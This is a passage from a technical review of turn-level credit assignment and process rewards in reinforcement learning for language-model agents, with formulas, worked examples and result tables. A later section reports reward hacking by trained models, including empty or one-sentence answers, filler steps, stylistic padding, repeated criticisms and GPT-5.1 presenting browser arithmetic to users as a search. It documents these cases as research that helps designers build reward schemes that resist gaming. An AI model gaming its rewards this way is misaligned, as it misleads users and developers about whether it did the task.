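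In the earlier example, four rollouts score 1, 0, 0 and 0, which gives the success an outcome advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. Suppose a judge scores turn 3 as 0 in the success, where the agent rereads a file, and as 1, 1 and 0 in the failures. The mean and standard deviation of these turn scores are both 0.5, so a turn scored 1 gets a turn term of +1 and a turn scored 0 gets −1.

| Turn 3 | Outcome only | Weight 0.5 | Weight 1 |
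|---|---|---|---|
| Rereading in the success | +1.73 | +1.23 | +0.73 |
| Good turn in a failure | −0.58 | −0.08 | +0.42 |
| Bad turn in a failure | −0.58 | −1.08 | −1.58 |

Training leaves the probability of good turns in failed rollouts almost unchanged at a weight of 0.5, but increases it at a weight of 1.

The turn term compares turns that have the same number in different rollouts, even though turn 3 may be a search in one rollout and a purchase in another. It also leaves out the scores of later turns, as does the similar formula for agents that use graphical interfaces.

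### Comparing actions taken in the same state

Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, compare only actions that the agent took in the same situation. Their method, GiGPO, searches a group of rollouts for moments when the environment was in an identical state, such as the same web page. For each action taken there, it calculates the discounted return that followed and subtracts the average for that state. Dividing by the standard deviation is optional. The result, $A^S$, joins the ordinary GRPO advantage of the whole rollout, $A^E$:

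$$A = A^E + \omega A^S$$

The weight $\omega$ was 1 in all the experiments. The method needs no judge because the credit for a turn comes from the rewards the rollouts already received.

In an example from a simulated shop, an agent looking at search results clicks the wrong item, goes back, clicks the correct one and buys it, for a reward of 1. In another rollout, it clicks "Next Page" on the same results and never finds the item. With a discount factor of 0.9, the wrong click has a return of 0.73, because it comes three moves before the purchase. The correct click has a return of 0.90, and "Next Page" has 0. Subtracting their average of 0.54 gives credits of +0.19, +0.36 and −0.54. These credits rank the actions correctly, but the wrong click still gets positive credit because the agent recovered from it and the group contains a worse action.

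Feng and colleagues tested GiGPO on household tasks (ALFWorld) and shopping tasks (WebShop), with three training runs for each setting. The table gives average success rates when both methods divide by the standard deviation.

| Task and model | GRPO | GiGPO |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 1.5B | 72.8% | 86.7% |
| ALFWorld, 7B | 77.6% | 90.8% |
| WebShop, 1.5B | 56.8% | 65.0% |
| WebShop, 7B | 66.1% | 72.8% |

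The extra calculations added about half a second to a six-minute training iteration. The gains are large for so little compute, but they depend on states that repeat. In ALFWorld, more than 65% of states repeated, partly because an untrained agent often goes in loops. If no state repeats, as is likely for an agent that edits a large program or works on changing websites, $A^S$ is zero and the method is the same as GRPO. The comparison also ignores what the agent learned earlier. Two agents on the same page may have read different things before reaching it, and one may succeed because of what it read rather than its next click.

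### Checking tool calls by rule

Where states don't repeat, a program can still check whether a tool call worked. In *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents* (2026, first released in 2025), Wei, Zeng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer trivia questions by searching Wikipedia in one turn and answering in the next. For the search turn, the model receives 0.2 if the call runs and another 0.5 if the results contain the right answer. For the final answer, it receives 1 if the answer is exactly right, plus a little for correct formatting.

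With $A^T$ for the normalized score of the search and $A^O$ for that of the final answer, the two turns get

$$A_1 = A^T + \lambda A^O, \qquad A_2 = A^O$$

The search therefore gets credit for its own result and for the answer that follows, while the answer gets no credit for a good search. Wei and colleagues compared this method with two versions of GRPO. One used only the outcome reward, and the other added all the rewards together and gave both turns the same advantage.

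| Training | Exactly right answers |
|---|---|
| None | 4.7% |
| Outcome reward only | 0% |
| All rewards, same credit for both turns | 33.5% |
| All rewards, separate credit for each turn | 50.1% |

The outcome-only agent gradually stopped searching and lost nearly all its formatting reward. Its training had collapsed, so outperforming it is weak evidence that rewarding each turn helps. The last two rows are a better test because both methods use the same rewards. Between them, giving each turn its own credit added 16.6 points.

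This design is hard to extend to longer tasks. In the general version, the agent tries a group of actions from the same state at every turn, so the number of rollouts grows exponentially with the number of turns. With groups of 21, as in the experiment, five turns would take $21^4$, or 194,481, rollouts. For longer searches, Wei and colleagues instead used PPO, which has a critic, and had a language model judge the turns. This gave more correct answers than any other method they compared.

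A rule that rewards tool calls also has to stop the agent from collecting the reward again and again. *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026) trains agents that can either click through a program or call tools. It gives a bonus only for successful calls that do more than read information, and gives none for repeating a call with the same arguments.

### When sensible rewards lower performance

Even with good rules, someone has to decide how much each kind of action is worth. In *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*, Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026) trained agents to handle airline customers in Tau-Bench. They gave 1 for a tool call that exactly matched the reference solution, 0.3 for looking something up, 0.1 for any other change to the database, and small penalties for errors and repeated calls. Their 30-billion-parameter model passed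 58% of tests before training. Training with outcome rewards alone raised this to 68%, but training with these turn rewards lowered it to 54%.

Modecrua and colleagues emphasize that the two terms of the advantage can conflict. Because nearly every rollout contains lookups, a reward of 0.3 gives each lookup a turn term of only about +0.05. In a failed rollout the outcome term is about −0.87, so training makes the lookup less likely even though the designers wanted to encourage it.

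To fix this, they measured how often each kind of action appears in successes and in failures. Lookups appeared equally often in both, so their reward became 0. Database changes outside the reference solution were more common in failures, so their reward became −0.1. The new formula also credits each turn with the discounted rewards of later turns and gives the separate outcome term a weight of 0.3. A lookup three turns before a correct booking gets $0.9^3 = 0.73$ from that booking before normalization, although its own reward is 0. With these changes, the model passed 69.5% of tests.

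The experiment is weak evidence about turn rewards because differences in the training setup mattered at least as much. The researchers estimate that 70% of the 14-point gap came from the learning rate, which was three times as high in the outcome-only run, and only 5% came from the conflict they emphasize. The final lead over outcome-only training is 1.5 points, or three of 200 test conversations. Another outcome-only run, with ordinary GRPO and eight times as many training steps, also ended at 54%.

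### A video editor that keeps looking

Zhao and colleagues, from the University of Pennsylvania and the company Philo Labs, held more of the setup constant. They trained Qwen3.5-9B to edit movie trailers with a command line and eight media tools. The four kinds of task were choosing shots, ordering them, setting where each clip starts and ends, and adding sound and transitions. Before training, the model took an average of 87 turns on the last kind, called Fine Cut, and 15 to 22 on the others.

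The researchers trained each version for 50 updates on 716 tasks and then tested it four times on 81 tasks from films not in the training data. Gemini 3.8 Flash judged every turn three times to produce the turn rewards. A program scored the finished work on the two simplest kinds of task, a different Gemini model scored Fine Cut, and a combination of the two scored the remaining kind.

| Training | Overall score | Fine Cut score | Tool calls per rollout | Rollouts cut off |
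|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.284 | 0.152 | 61 | 1.5% |
| Outcome reward only | 0.413 | 0.201 | 52 | 0.3% |
| Turn rewards, fixed weight | 0.334 | 0.239 | 166 | 44.1% |
| Turn rewards, decaying weight | 0.447 | 0.293 | 99 | 6.2% |
| Self-distillation, reference answers | 0.277 | 0.162 | 63 | 1.5% |
| Self-distillation, suggestions | 0.044 | 0.000 | 19 | 0.0% |

Turn rewards with a decaying weight helped mainly on Fine Cut. On the other three kinds of task, the average was 0.568, compared with 0.559 for outcome rewards alone. Zhao and colleagues think Fine Cut may have gained more partly because long rollouts mix good and bad turns. The judge rated 17% of the untrained model's Fine Cut turns as good and 36% as bad. On the other tasks, 43% to 55% were good and 9% to 12% were bad. An outcome reward gives good and bad turns in a rollout the same credit, which would matter most on Fine Cut.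 However, the judge model also supplied the turn rewards, so its ratings are not an independent check.

With the weight fixed at 0.5, the agent inspected more frames, reasoned at greater length and corrected itself more often. Late in training, it often used up its budget of turns or text gathering evidence before it delivered anything. After update 30, its turn rewards kept rising while its outcome rewards fell. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the judge rewarded habits that are useful in moderation and the agent then overused them.

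The formula shows how this could happen. If the judge rates another look at the footage above handing in the edit, the turn term discourages handing it in. The outcome term should correct this, but it is 0 for the whole group if every rollout runs out of budget and scores 0. The agent then learns only from the judge's ratings.

In the version with a decaying weight, $\lambda$ stayed at 0.5 until update 20 and fell to 0 by update 30. The agent still inspected 130 frames of footage per rollout, compared with 84 under outcome rewards alone, but it usually finished. Zhao and colleagues chose this schedule after seeing where the fixed-weight run went wrong, so a different task might need its own trial run. The repeated tests measure only how much a trained model's scores vary, and a second training run could end differently.

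The self-distillation versions used no rewards. The student learned only from its teacher, a frozen copy of the original model that had extra information. When the teacher got reference answers, the student hardly changed. The 5% of turns where teacher and student disagreed most accounted for 47% of the total disagreement but only 18% of the tokens, so averaging over all tokens may have weakened the useful part of the signal.

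When the teacher instead got a suggestion for each turn from Gemini 3.8 Flash, the disagreement was about 15 times as large and the student got worse. Its reasoning shrank from 644 characters per turn to 59, and in 35% of rollouts it never looked at an image. This is likely because a teacher with a suggestion has little left to work out, and the student copied its brevity without having the suggestion. Zhao and colleagues didn't test this explanation and leave the cause open.

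### Penalties for bad actions

*RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) proposes penalizing bad actions and rewarding success only through the outcome reward. This is because a program can easily detect a command that deletes a database, but judging whether an edit is making progress is difficult. Li works at Pine AI, which builds agents that make phone calls for people, and Shi is at the University of Washington. They directed the work by voice while a coding agent, Claude Code, ran the experiments and wrote the paper.

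Their argument starts from the fact that GRPO learns only from differences within a group. Let a rollout's reward be $R = O + \beta\Phi$, where $O$ is the outcome and $\Phi$ is a score for the actions along the way. The variance of the reward within a group is

$$\mathrm{Var}(R) = \mathrm{Var}(O) + \beta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\Phi) + 2\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}(O,\Phi)$$

If all rollouts fail or all succeed, $O$ is the same for each, so the first and last terms are zero. The agent can then learn only if the rollouts differ in $\Phi$. Suppose all four rollouts in a group fail, but two delete files they should have kept and lose a point for it. Their scores of −1, −1, 0 and 0 have a variance of 0.25, so the update can make such deletions less likely.

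A reward for progress can also supply this variance, but only if some rollouts get further than others. In software repair, Li and Shi rewarded the share of hidden tests passed, but every early rollout passed none, so the agent learned nothing from the reward. In theorem proving, a program could count the goals left to prove, and this number differed between rollouts. With this progress reward, a 4-billion-parameter model reached 90% success after an average of 4.4 training iterations, compared with 7.0 for outcome rewards alone. A designer can measure the variance on a few rollouts before training to predict which case applies.

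To apply the penalties, a program checks each action against fixed rules. It subtracts reward from the tokens of an action that breaks a rule and adds reward for an action that meets a requirement, such as verifying a customer's identity before making a change. The method normalizes these scores separately from the outcome reward so that neither outweighs the other. Li and Shi tested it with a 4-billion-parameter model on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench, training each version five times.

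| | With penalties | Outcome reward only |
|---|---|---|
| Violations per rollout | 0.66 | 3.71 |
| Tasks solved | 9.7% | 12.2% |
| Productive actions per rollout | about 13 | about 4 |

The difference in tasks solved is smaller than the variation between runs. The agent also took more productive actions, so it didn't avoid violations by doing less. However, both versions failed about nine tasks in ten. A more capable agent may solve some tasks by breaking a rule, and the penalties would then make it solve fewer tasks. On simpler tasks that Li and Shi designed, agents of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters kept a high success rate with almost no violations.

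With the penalties but no outcome reward, the agent's success rate fell to zero in every run, because the surest way to avoid a penalty is to do nothing. Li and Shi call this the *inaction trap*. Adding an outcome reward doesn't always prevent it. Suppose an agent loses 0.1 points for each violation and gains 1 point for a success. If the penalties and the outcome reward were simply added, an agent with 3.71 violations per rollout and a 12% success rate would average $0.12 - 0.37 = -0.25$, while an agent that does nothing would get 0.

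Li and Shi recommend penalizing specific actions but never a lack of progress, because an agent can avoid a penalty for unproductive steps by taking no steps at all. They also start training with a few scripted examples of good behavior, because the agent can't earn credit for following a rule if it never does so. Without these examples and the credit for meeting requirements, training didn't reliably produce agents that both succeeded and followed the rules.

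Differences in reward within a group help only if higher rewards reflect progress on the task. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) rewarded agents in ALFWorld for predicting what they would observe next. In every run, the predictions became nearly perfect, but the success rate fell to zero and rollouts lasted until the time limit.

### Spreading the credit evenly

Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Coverage, Not Targeting* that choosing which turns deserve credit is often a mistake. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model to serve a shop's customers in τ²-bench, where a program compares the final database with the correct one. In each of five repetitions, they collected one batch of rollouts and used it to update several copies of the model once each. The copies therefore differed only in the reward and how it was divided among the turns.

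| Reward for the rollout | Turns that get credit | Score on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No training | | 0.522 |
| Success or failure | All | 0.484 |
| Partial credit for the final database | All | 0.563 |
| Partial credit for the final database | Those that moved the database towards the goal | 0.510 |
| Partial credit for the final database | Random ones (four repetitions) | 0.513 |

The score is the share of required database changes that the agent made correctly. The best version used only a finer outcome reward that every turn shared, with no turn rewards. Directing the same credit to turns that made visible progress was no better than directing it to random turns.

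Zhou and colleagues attribute this to what the program can check. To exchange a product, the agent has to look up the customer, find the order and find a replacement before it changes the database. Successful rollouts needed a chain of five to eight such tool calls, but in 98% of rollouts all the measurable progress came in one turn, the final database change. Targeted credit therefore reinforces that turn but not the lookups that made it possible.

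They measure the problem by the share of the chain that the program can check, which is about 0.15 here. In a small simulation, targeted credit beat even credit only when this share was above about 0.8. A second benchmark, BFCL V3, checks the state after every turn, but lookups don't change the state, so the share is only about 0.4. On BFCL V3, targeted credit lowered the success rate by 3.6 points compared with even credit, and random credit lowered it by 3.4.

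Another experiment kept the total credit constant and changed how many turns shared it. Compared with spreading the credit over every turn, putting it all on one turn was 4.8 points worse, and sharing it among the roughly three turns that the program could check was 1.7 points worse. Sharing it among all tool calls was about as good. This is the best evidence for the paper's explanation, because it came from 20 repetitions with a model from a different family.

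The limit of 0.8 is much less certain. When Zhou and colleagues added information to a real model's training to raise the share, targeted credit still didn't win. All their tests on real models also stop after one update, so they can't show whether targeted credit would catch up later or lead to endless inspection, as in the video study.

### What could reconcile the results

The targeted version in *Coverage, Not Targeting* takes credit away from most turns. GiGPO, the two-turn search agent and the video editor keep an outcome term that applies to every turn and add credit for individual turns. This difference probably explains much of the apparent conflict. When Feng and colleagues removed the outcome term from GiGPO, success fell sharply on all their tasks, as Zhou and colleagues would expect.

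Giving earlier turns credit for later progress also works. Zhou and colleagues credited each turn with all the measurable progress from that turn onwards, so lookups shared the credit for the final change. This scored at least as well as even credit in five repetitions. Modecrua and colleagues' revised formula similarly passes rewards back to earlier turns.

Task length has a less consistent effect. In the video study, turn rewards helped mainly on the longest tasks, but the search agent gained 16.6 points with only two turns. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) reports top results on long tasks with outcome rewards alone, by exploring more widely and limiting how far each update moves the model. Longer tasks make credit harder to assign, but they don't make turn rewards more accurate.

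The accuracy of turn rewards depends on what the checker can verify. A program can check whether search results contain the answer, which is most of what makes a search useful in a trivia task. It can also detect a forbidden command, but it can't determine from a database whether a lookup was needed. In such cases, sampling can replace the checker. *PivotRL* (2026) tries several actions at intermediate turns of existing rollouts and trains on the turns that prove informative. Because PivotRL tests the turns directly, the evidence against targeting visible progress doesn't apply to it.

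The weight a turn reward can safely have depends on its source. GiGPO gave its turn term a weight of 1 throughout training, while the video agent had problems at 0.5. GiGPO calculates its turn term from the outcome, so an agent that keeps inspecting and never finishes gets no return for any of its turns, but a judge can keep giving high scores to the same behavior.

None of these studies varies length, checker and weight separately. One useful test would apply the random-turn control from *Coverage, Not Targeting* to the formula from the video study. Researchers would keep the outcome term, shuffle the judge's scores among the turns of each rollout, and train for the full 50 updates. If the agent improved as much on Fine Cut as it did with unshuffled scores, the gain would not have come from knowing which turns were good.

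## How do agents exploit the rewards for their steps?

The video-editing agent collected step rewards by inspecting footage without delivering an edit. Other agents have collected them without doing the task by padding their answers, stopping after one harmless sentence, copying a style that scores well, repeating a point that has already earned reward, or calling tools for no good purpose. Which exploit appears depends on how designers score the steps and combine the scores, and blocking one exploit can make another more rewarding.

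### More steps earn more

Suppose a process reward model (PRM) gives 0.9 to a sound step and 0.1 to a wrong one. One solution has ten steps, one of them wrong, and another has three sound steps. The reward for each solution depends on how the designer combines the scores:

| Combination | Ten steps, one wrong | Three sound steps |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 8.2 | 2.7 |
| Average | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Product | 0.04 | 0.73 |
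| Minimum | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Summing the step rewards gives the flawed solution three times the reward of the sound one. Averaging them ranks the two correctly, but an agent can raise the average by adding filler steps. After 90 more steps at 0.9, the flawed solution would average 0.89. The product, which Lightman and colleagues used to pick solutions, penalizes length, so even ten sound steps at 0.9 get only 0.35. The minimum avoids both problems, because extra steps at 0.9 don't change it in either solution.

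Reinforcement learning normally credits each step with the sum of the rewards from that step onward. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) identifies this as the main cause of reward hacking with PRMs. In one of its examples, an answer opens with three planning steps and then makes mistakes in a six-step solution. Under the sum, the planning steps get credits of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, while all six solution steps get negative credit. Training on these credits makes planning more likely and solving less likely. One agent, asked to add three trigonometric terms, wrote seven steps with headings, ending with a step to combine the results, but never calculated anything.

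Their alternative gives credit according to the worst step. If $r_w$ is the lowest score in the solution and $w$ is its position, step $t$ gets

$$G_t = \begin{cases} r_w & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w \end{cases}$$

If step 7 is the wrong one in the ten-step solution, steps 1 to 7 each get 0.1 and steps 8 to 10 get 0. The algorithm then subtracts a baseline computed from other solutions to the same problem. To avoid rewriting the training code, Cheng and colleagues keep the sum and convert the scores first:

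$$r_i^* = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

At $T = 0.1$, the value they use, nearly all the weight falls on the lowest score. The converted scores in the example add up to 0.10 for the flawed solution and 0.90 for the sound one.

They trained three models on about 8,000 competition problems, using a PRM trained on the human labels in PRM800K. With the sum, training collapsed at update 25. By update 80, the 7-billion-parameter math model averaged about 30% on five mathematics benchmarks, down from 39.5% before training. Checking the final answers to a tenth of the problems didn't prevent the collapse. With the minimum, training stayed stable for more than 200 updates. The table gives the average score of the best saved version of each model.

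| Model | Before | Answer checks only | PRM only | PRM and 10% answer checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |

The combination in the last column scored highest for all three models, but almost all of its largest lead, 5 points over answer checks for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, comes from AMC23, a set of only 40 problems. On the other four benchmarks, that lead averages 0.6 points. The runs with a PRM needed only about 30% as many updates as answer checks alone to reach the same accuracy on MATH problems, but this count leaves out the compute for running the PRM on every solution.

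### Saying nothing wrong by saying nothing

The table shows only the best version of each model, so it leaves out how the PRM-only runs ended. At update 270, the PRM's reward rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The agent had started to answer mathematics problems with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all. Cheng and colleagues saw hacking in every experiment that relied on the PRM alone.

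Scoring a solution by its lowest step score probably contributes to this. Cutting a solution short can never reduce that score, so the safest answer is a very short one. The PRM also reads from left to right and scores each step without information about whether another will follow, so a polite opening phrase, which contains no mistake, gets the same score even when it is the entire answer.

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, produced the same failure with a different PRM. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on problems from the 2024 AIME competition, using GRPO with a PRM's score as the only reward. One of their PRMs, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, looks for the first wrong step, and the reward was the minimum of its scores. Within 100 training iterations, the reward reached its maximum of 1.0 and accuracy fell to 0%. The model answered every problem with "Alright,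 let's solve this problem step by step."

This result shows that the minimum does not protect against empty answers, but it is weaker evidence of how often they would appear in ordinary training. The AIME problems were far too hard for such a small model, so it had almost no chance of earning more reward by solving them. A stronger model, or the same model on easier problems, could also have raised its reward by reasoning better.

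An agent can also reduce the number of steps without writing less. Cheng and colleagues tried a baseline that subtracted the other solutions' average reward per step from every step. Suppose that average is 0.1 and two solutions each earn 0.6 in total. The one with two steps keeps 0.4, while the one with ten steps ends at −0.4. Their program started a new step at every blank line, so the agent learned to leave out blank lines and write its whole solution as one step. The PRM could no longer judge the steps separately. The researchers fixed this by computing the baseline per token and dividing by the maximum length of an answer, so that the baseline no longer depended on the number of steps.

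Empty answers are harder to fix within the PRM because its score for each step does not depend on later steps. Cheng and colleagues recommend adding some answer checks, since an empty reply always fails them. Their training remained stable when they used the minimum and checked answers on a tenth of the problems. They also suggest replacing the PRM with a model that writes out its judgement, which might detect incomplete answers, but they did not test this.

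### How the labels change the exploit

Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, found that the way a PRM learns what counts as an error affects when hacking starts and what it looks like. They trained a PRM without human labels or known answers. Their method inserts a plus sign after each step that it assumes is correct and a minus sign after the first step that it assumes is wrong. It then looks up how likely a language model would have been to write those signs. If $p_t^+$ and $p_t^-$ are the probabilities of a plus and a minus after step $t$, the score for a first error at step $j$ is

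$$S(j) = \log p_j^- + \sum_{t<j} \log p_t^+$$

For a solution with no error, the score is the sum of $\log p_t^+$ over all steps. Suppose the model's probabilities for a plus sign after three steps are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. Placing the first error at step 3 scores −0.69, the highest of the four possible scores, while no error scores −1.53. The method scores several solutions together in one long text, so that the marks on earlier solutions serve as examples for later ones. It then trains the PRM by reinforcement learning to choose marks with a high combined score.

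For comparison, the researchers trained a PRM from the same language model on the same solutions, but with the human labels. They then trained each of three models with each PRM, using the minimum method from *Stop Summation*, and ran each combination three times for up to 532 iterations.

| Model in training | PRM with human labels | PRM without labels |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Hacking at about iteration 30 | Hacking at about iteration 100 |
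| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Hacking before iteration 50 | None seen |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Hacking after several hundred iterations | None seen |

With the human-labeled PRM, all three models ended up writing empty or almost empty replies, which still earned a reward of about 0.65. With the unsupervised PRM, the hacking in Qwen2.5-7B was milder. When asked for the sum of the values of $n$ for which $|2n-7|=3$, the model correctly explained that $2n-7$ must be 3 or −3 and then stopped, earning 0.99 for that single step.

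The researchers tested whether the labels or the training method caused the difference. They trained another PRM with supervision, using labels produced by the unsupervised PRM. The model it rewarded no longer gave empty replies, but still exploited the reward by writing its whole solution as a single step. In the published example, that solution was complete and correct. The type of hacking therefore seems to depend mostly on the pattern of the labels. Gadetsky and colleagues suggest that a PRM may overfit to patterns in the human labels, but they leave the exact cause open.

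A PRM's accuracy at finding errors did not predict how well it resisted hacking. On ProcessBench, which measures this accuracy, the unsupervised PRM averaged 48.4. The human-labeled PRM in *Stop Summation* averaged 57.5, yet agents exploited it in every run that lacked answer checks. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different training settings, but it suggests that designers need to test a PRM by training agents against it.

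The new experiments also weaken the case for checking only a tenth of the answers. With the human-labeled PRM, all three models still ended up hacking the reward despite these checks, and in one run of the smallest model the hacking started earlier than without them. A rough calculation shows why a tenth may be too few. If a model solves 70% of its problems and gets a reward of 1 for each correct answer that the program checks, the checks add an average of only 0.07 per problem. An empty reply misses out on that 0.07 but still gets a higher total reward whenever the PRM scores it more than 0.07 above a real solution. Gadetsky and colleagues suggest that more checks, or a greater weight on them, might work better.

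The learning rate may explain part of the disagreement about timing. Cheng and colleagues halved it for their PRM-only runs, while the later study used the full rate throughout. A lower rate would probably delay hacking even if the PRM were equally easy to exploit.

### Style in place of substance

The other PRM in *Reward Under Attack*, Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B, estimates the chance that a solution will succeed, and the reward was the PRM's score for the last step. Empty answers did not earn a high reward here. The model instead learned to write elaborate solutions that looked competent but were almost always wrong. Its reward climbed from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while its accuracy never went above 4%.

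To find out how much of the gain came from style, Tiwari and colleagues had a language model rephrase the trained model's solutions to problems from the 2025 competition without changing the mathematics. If the higher score had come from the reasoning, it should have stayed high after the rephrasing.

| Solutions | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.246 |
| After training | 0.641 |
| After training, rephrased | 0.472 |

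Rephrasing removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. Accuracy stayed close to zero, so the remaining 57% does not necessarily reflect better reasoning. The model may have learned features that rephrasing doesn't remove, such as the layout of a convincing argument or the kinds of calculation that correct solutions usually contain.

A test on ordinary solutions would have missed this problem. When the researchers rephrased solutions that had not been optimized for a PRM's score, the score from a larger version of the Skywork PRM fell by only 0.02 on average. Training had moved the model towards unusual wording for which the PRM's scores were much less stable. Tiwari and colleagues therefore recommend that developers stress-test a PRM by training an agent against it before they use it, in addition to testing the PRM on fixed examples.

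They also suggest combining PRMs with different weaknesses, and training PRMs on fluent solutions that contain errors. Combining the Skywork and Qwen PRMs would have made both exploits harder, because the Skywork PRM did not reward the empty sentence and the Qwen PRM checks elaborate solutions for wrong steps. But the paper does not test whether an agent could learn to earn high rewards from both PRMs at once.

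### Repetition

A model can earn reward more than once for the same point if the scorer counts every copy. This happened when Wang, Wang and colleagues trained language models to compare two answers to the same request (*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, 2026). The model criticizes both answers, then names the better one. It earns 1 for choosing the answer people preferred, plus a bonus if its criticisms match a human reviewer's. Another language model picks out the main points in the model's and the reviewer's criticisms and measures their overlap.

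At first the researchers rewarded the model for recall, the share of the reviewer's points that the model also made. The model learned to list as many criticisms as possible. Its reward rose, but its benchmark performance fell. The researchers then switched to F1, which also accounts for precision, the share of the model's own points that match the reviewer's. The model got around this by repeating the same criticism.

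An example shows how both exploits can work. Suppose the reviewer made two points, and the grader counts each copy of a criticism separately.

| The model's criticisms | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One that matches and one that doesn't | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Twenty, including both of the reviewer's | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.18 |
| One that matches, written nine times, and one that doesn't | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.64 |

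The long list has the highest recall and the lowest F1. The repeated criticism has the highest F1, although it contains the same information as the first row. The difference matters because the model gets its bonus only if F1 is above 0.5. In the actual training, replies eventually became extremely long and the reward for criticisms kept rising, while the model chose the right answer less often. Wang and colleagues responded by telling the grader to check first whether the model was repeating itself.

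The model also received the bonus only when it had chosen the right answer. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 63.4% accuracy over seven benchmarks, compared with 62.8% when wrong choices could also receive the bonus and 61.6% with no bonus. The gain from this condition is small, but without it the measured quality of the criticisms stopped improving late in training and sometimes declined.

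An agent can evade a check for repetition by varying its words. Cheng and colleagues saw this in a run that combined PRM rewards at double weight with answer checks on a tenth of the problems. Until update 360, only wrong answers were long and highly repetitive. Then the agent produced some repetitive answers that were correct, and the answer checker gave them full reward. Training collapsed within five updates. The researchers tried giving no reward to correct answers in which a program detected repeated text, but this hardly helped because the agent learned to repeat the same content in different words.

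### Rewarded gestures

Some actions usually accompany good work, but an agent can easily perform them without doing that work. GPT-5.1, one of the models behind ChatGPT, used its browser as a calculator and presented this to the user as a search. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) calls this "calculator hacking". It had the highest rate of all the misaligned behaviors that OpenAI tracked in the reasoning models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4.

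In December 2025, OpenAI's researchers explained that a training bug had rewarded superficial use of the web tool, and that the resulting behavior made up most of GPT-5.1's deception of users. Looking something up often makes an answer more reliable, but a browser call that only does arithmetic could earn the same reward. They did not say whether the reward was for each call or for the whole reply, so it may not have been a step reward in the strict sense. The case still shows that rewarding the appearance of an action can affect a product with hundreds of millions of users.

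In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe a method for finding new misbehavior before a model's release. They take real conversations with an older model, replace its last reply with one from the new model, and use an automated system to look for problems. A retrospective test showed that this method would have revealed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1.

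The method was much less reliable at predicting how common the behavior would be in a later model:

| Model | Cases per 100,000 replies |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11.0 |
| GPT-5.4, forecast | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.4, in use | 35.2 |

The forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21, the largest miss among the 20 behaviors in the study. Williams and colleagues attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulation and the live product. Those differences don't explain why the behavior became three times as common as in GPT-5.2. It still appeared in only about one reply in 2,800. The rates depend on another model's judgement of what counts as a case and cover only part of ChatGPT's traffic.

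### Are step rewards easier to exploit than outcome rewards?

The training experiments suggest that step rewards are easier to exploit than rewards for correct final answers. In the two studies that used the minimum method, agents exploited the human-labeled PRMs in every setting without answer checks. Neither study reports hacking in the runs that rewarded only correct final answers, which used the same models and problems. The PRM-only runs often produced good models before the hacking began, so a developer who watched accuracy could have stopped training in time.

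Agents may exploit step rewards partly because they can earn them without finishing the task, as the boat did when it kept hitting the same targets. Step rewards also depend on many more judgements than an outcome reward does, and an agent needs to find only one kind of step that earns too much.

However, these experiments changed both when rewards were given and how they were computed. The outcome reward came from a program that compared the final answer with a known one, while the step rewards came from a neural network that could score steps incorrectly. DeepSeek had similar trouble with a learned model that rated whole answers for helpfulness, so learned scorers may be the main problem. GiGPO also supports this view, since its step rewards improved agents without a learned scorer.

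Outcome rewards can also reinforce bad reasoning. Wang and colleagues found that models often chose the better of two answers for reasons that did not match the human reviewer's. This happened in 26% of correct choices by Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% by a smaller model trained for the task. With only two options, even a random guess is right half the time, so flawed reasoning can still earn the reward. In mathematics, where there are many possible answers, the researchers rarely found a correct answer with invalid reasoning. The percentages may be somewhat too high, because a valid criticism that the reviewer did not mention could count as flawed. On 49 examples, this way of judging criticisms agreed with the researchers' own labels 92% of the time.

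The collapse from repetitive answers is weaker evidence against outcome rewards. The answer checker did reward the repetition, but the PRM failed to penalize it, and the run gave the PRM's scores twice their usual weight. The disadvantage of outcome rewards is clearer for exploits that take several steps to set up, because a reward at the end also reinforces the setup. Agents can also exploit people's reactions to them, which can serve as either kind of reward.

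The kind of reward also affects how easy the exploit is to notice. If a model answers every problem with the same sentence, any test with known answers will immediately show an accuracy of zero. A model that picks the right answer for a bad reason passes the same test, so someone has to read its reasoning to find the problem.

A fairer comparison would train two scorers of the same size on the same solutions and labels, one to score steps and the other to score whole solutions. It would then train agents against each and compare how soon the reward stopped tracking true accuracy. None of the studies here did this, so the evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that learned step scorers are easier to exploit than exact answer checks.

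Wang and colleagues give step rewards only when the final result is correct, which removes the incentive to stop early. But this also gives up the main advantage of step rewards on hard tasks, because an agent that almost never succeeds would almost never receive them.

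## What do agents learn from people's immediate reactions?

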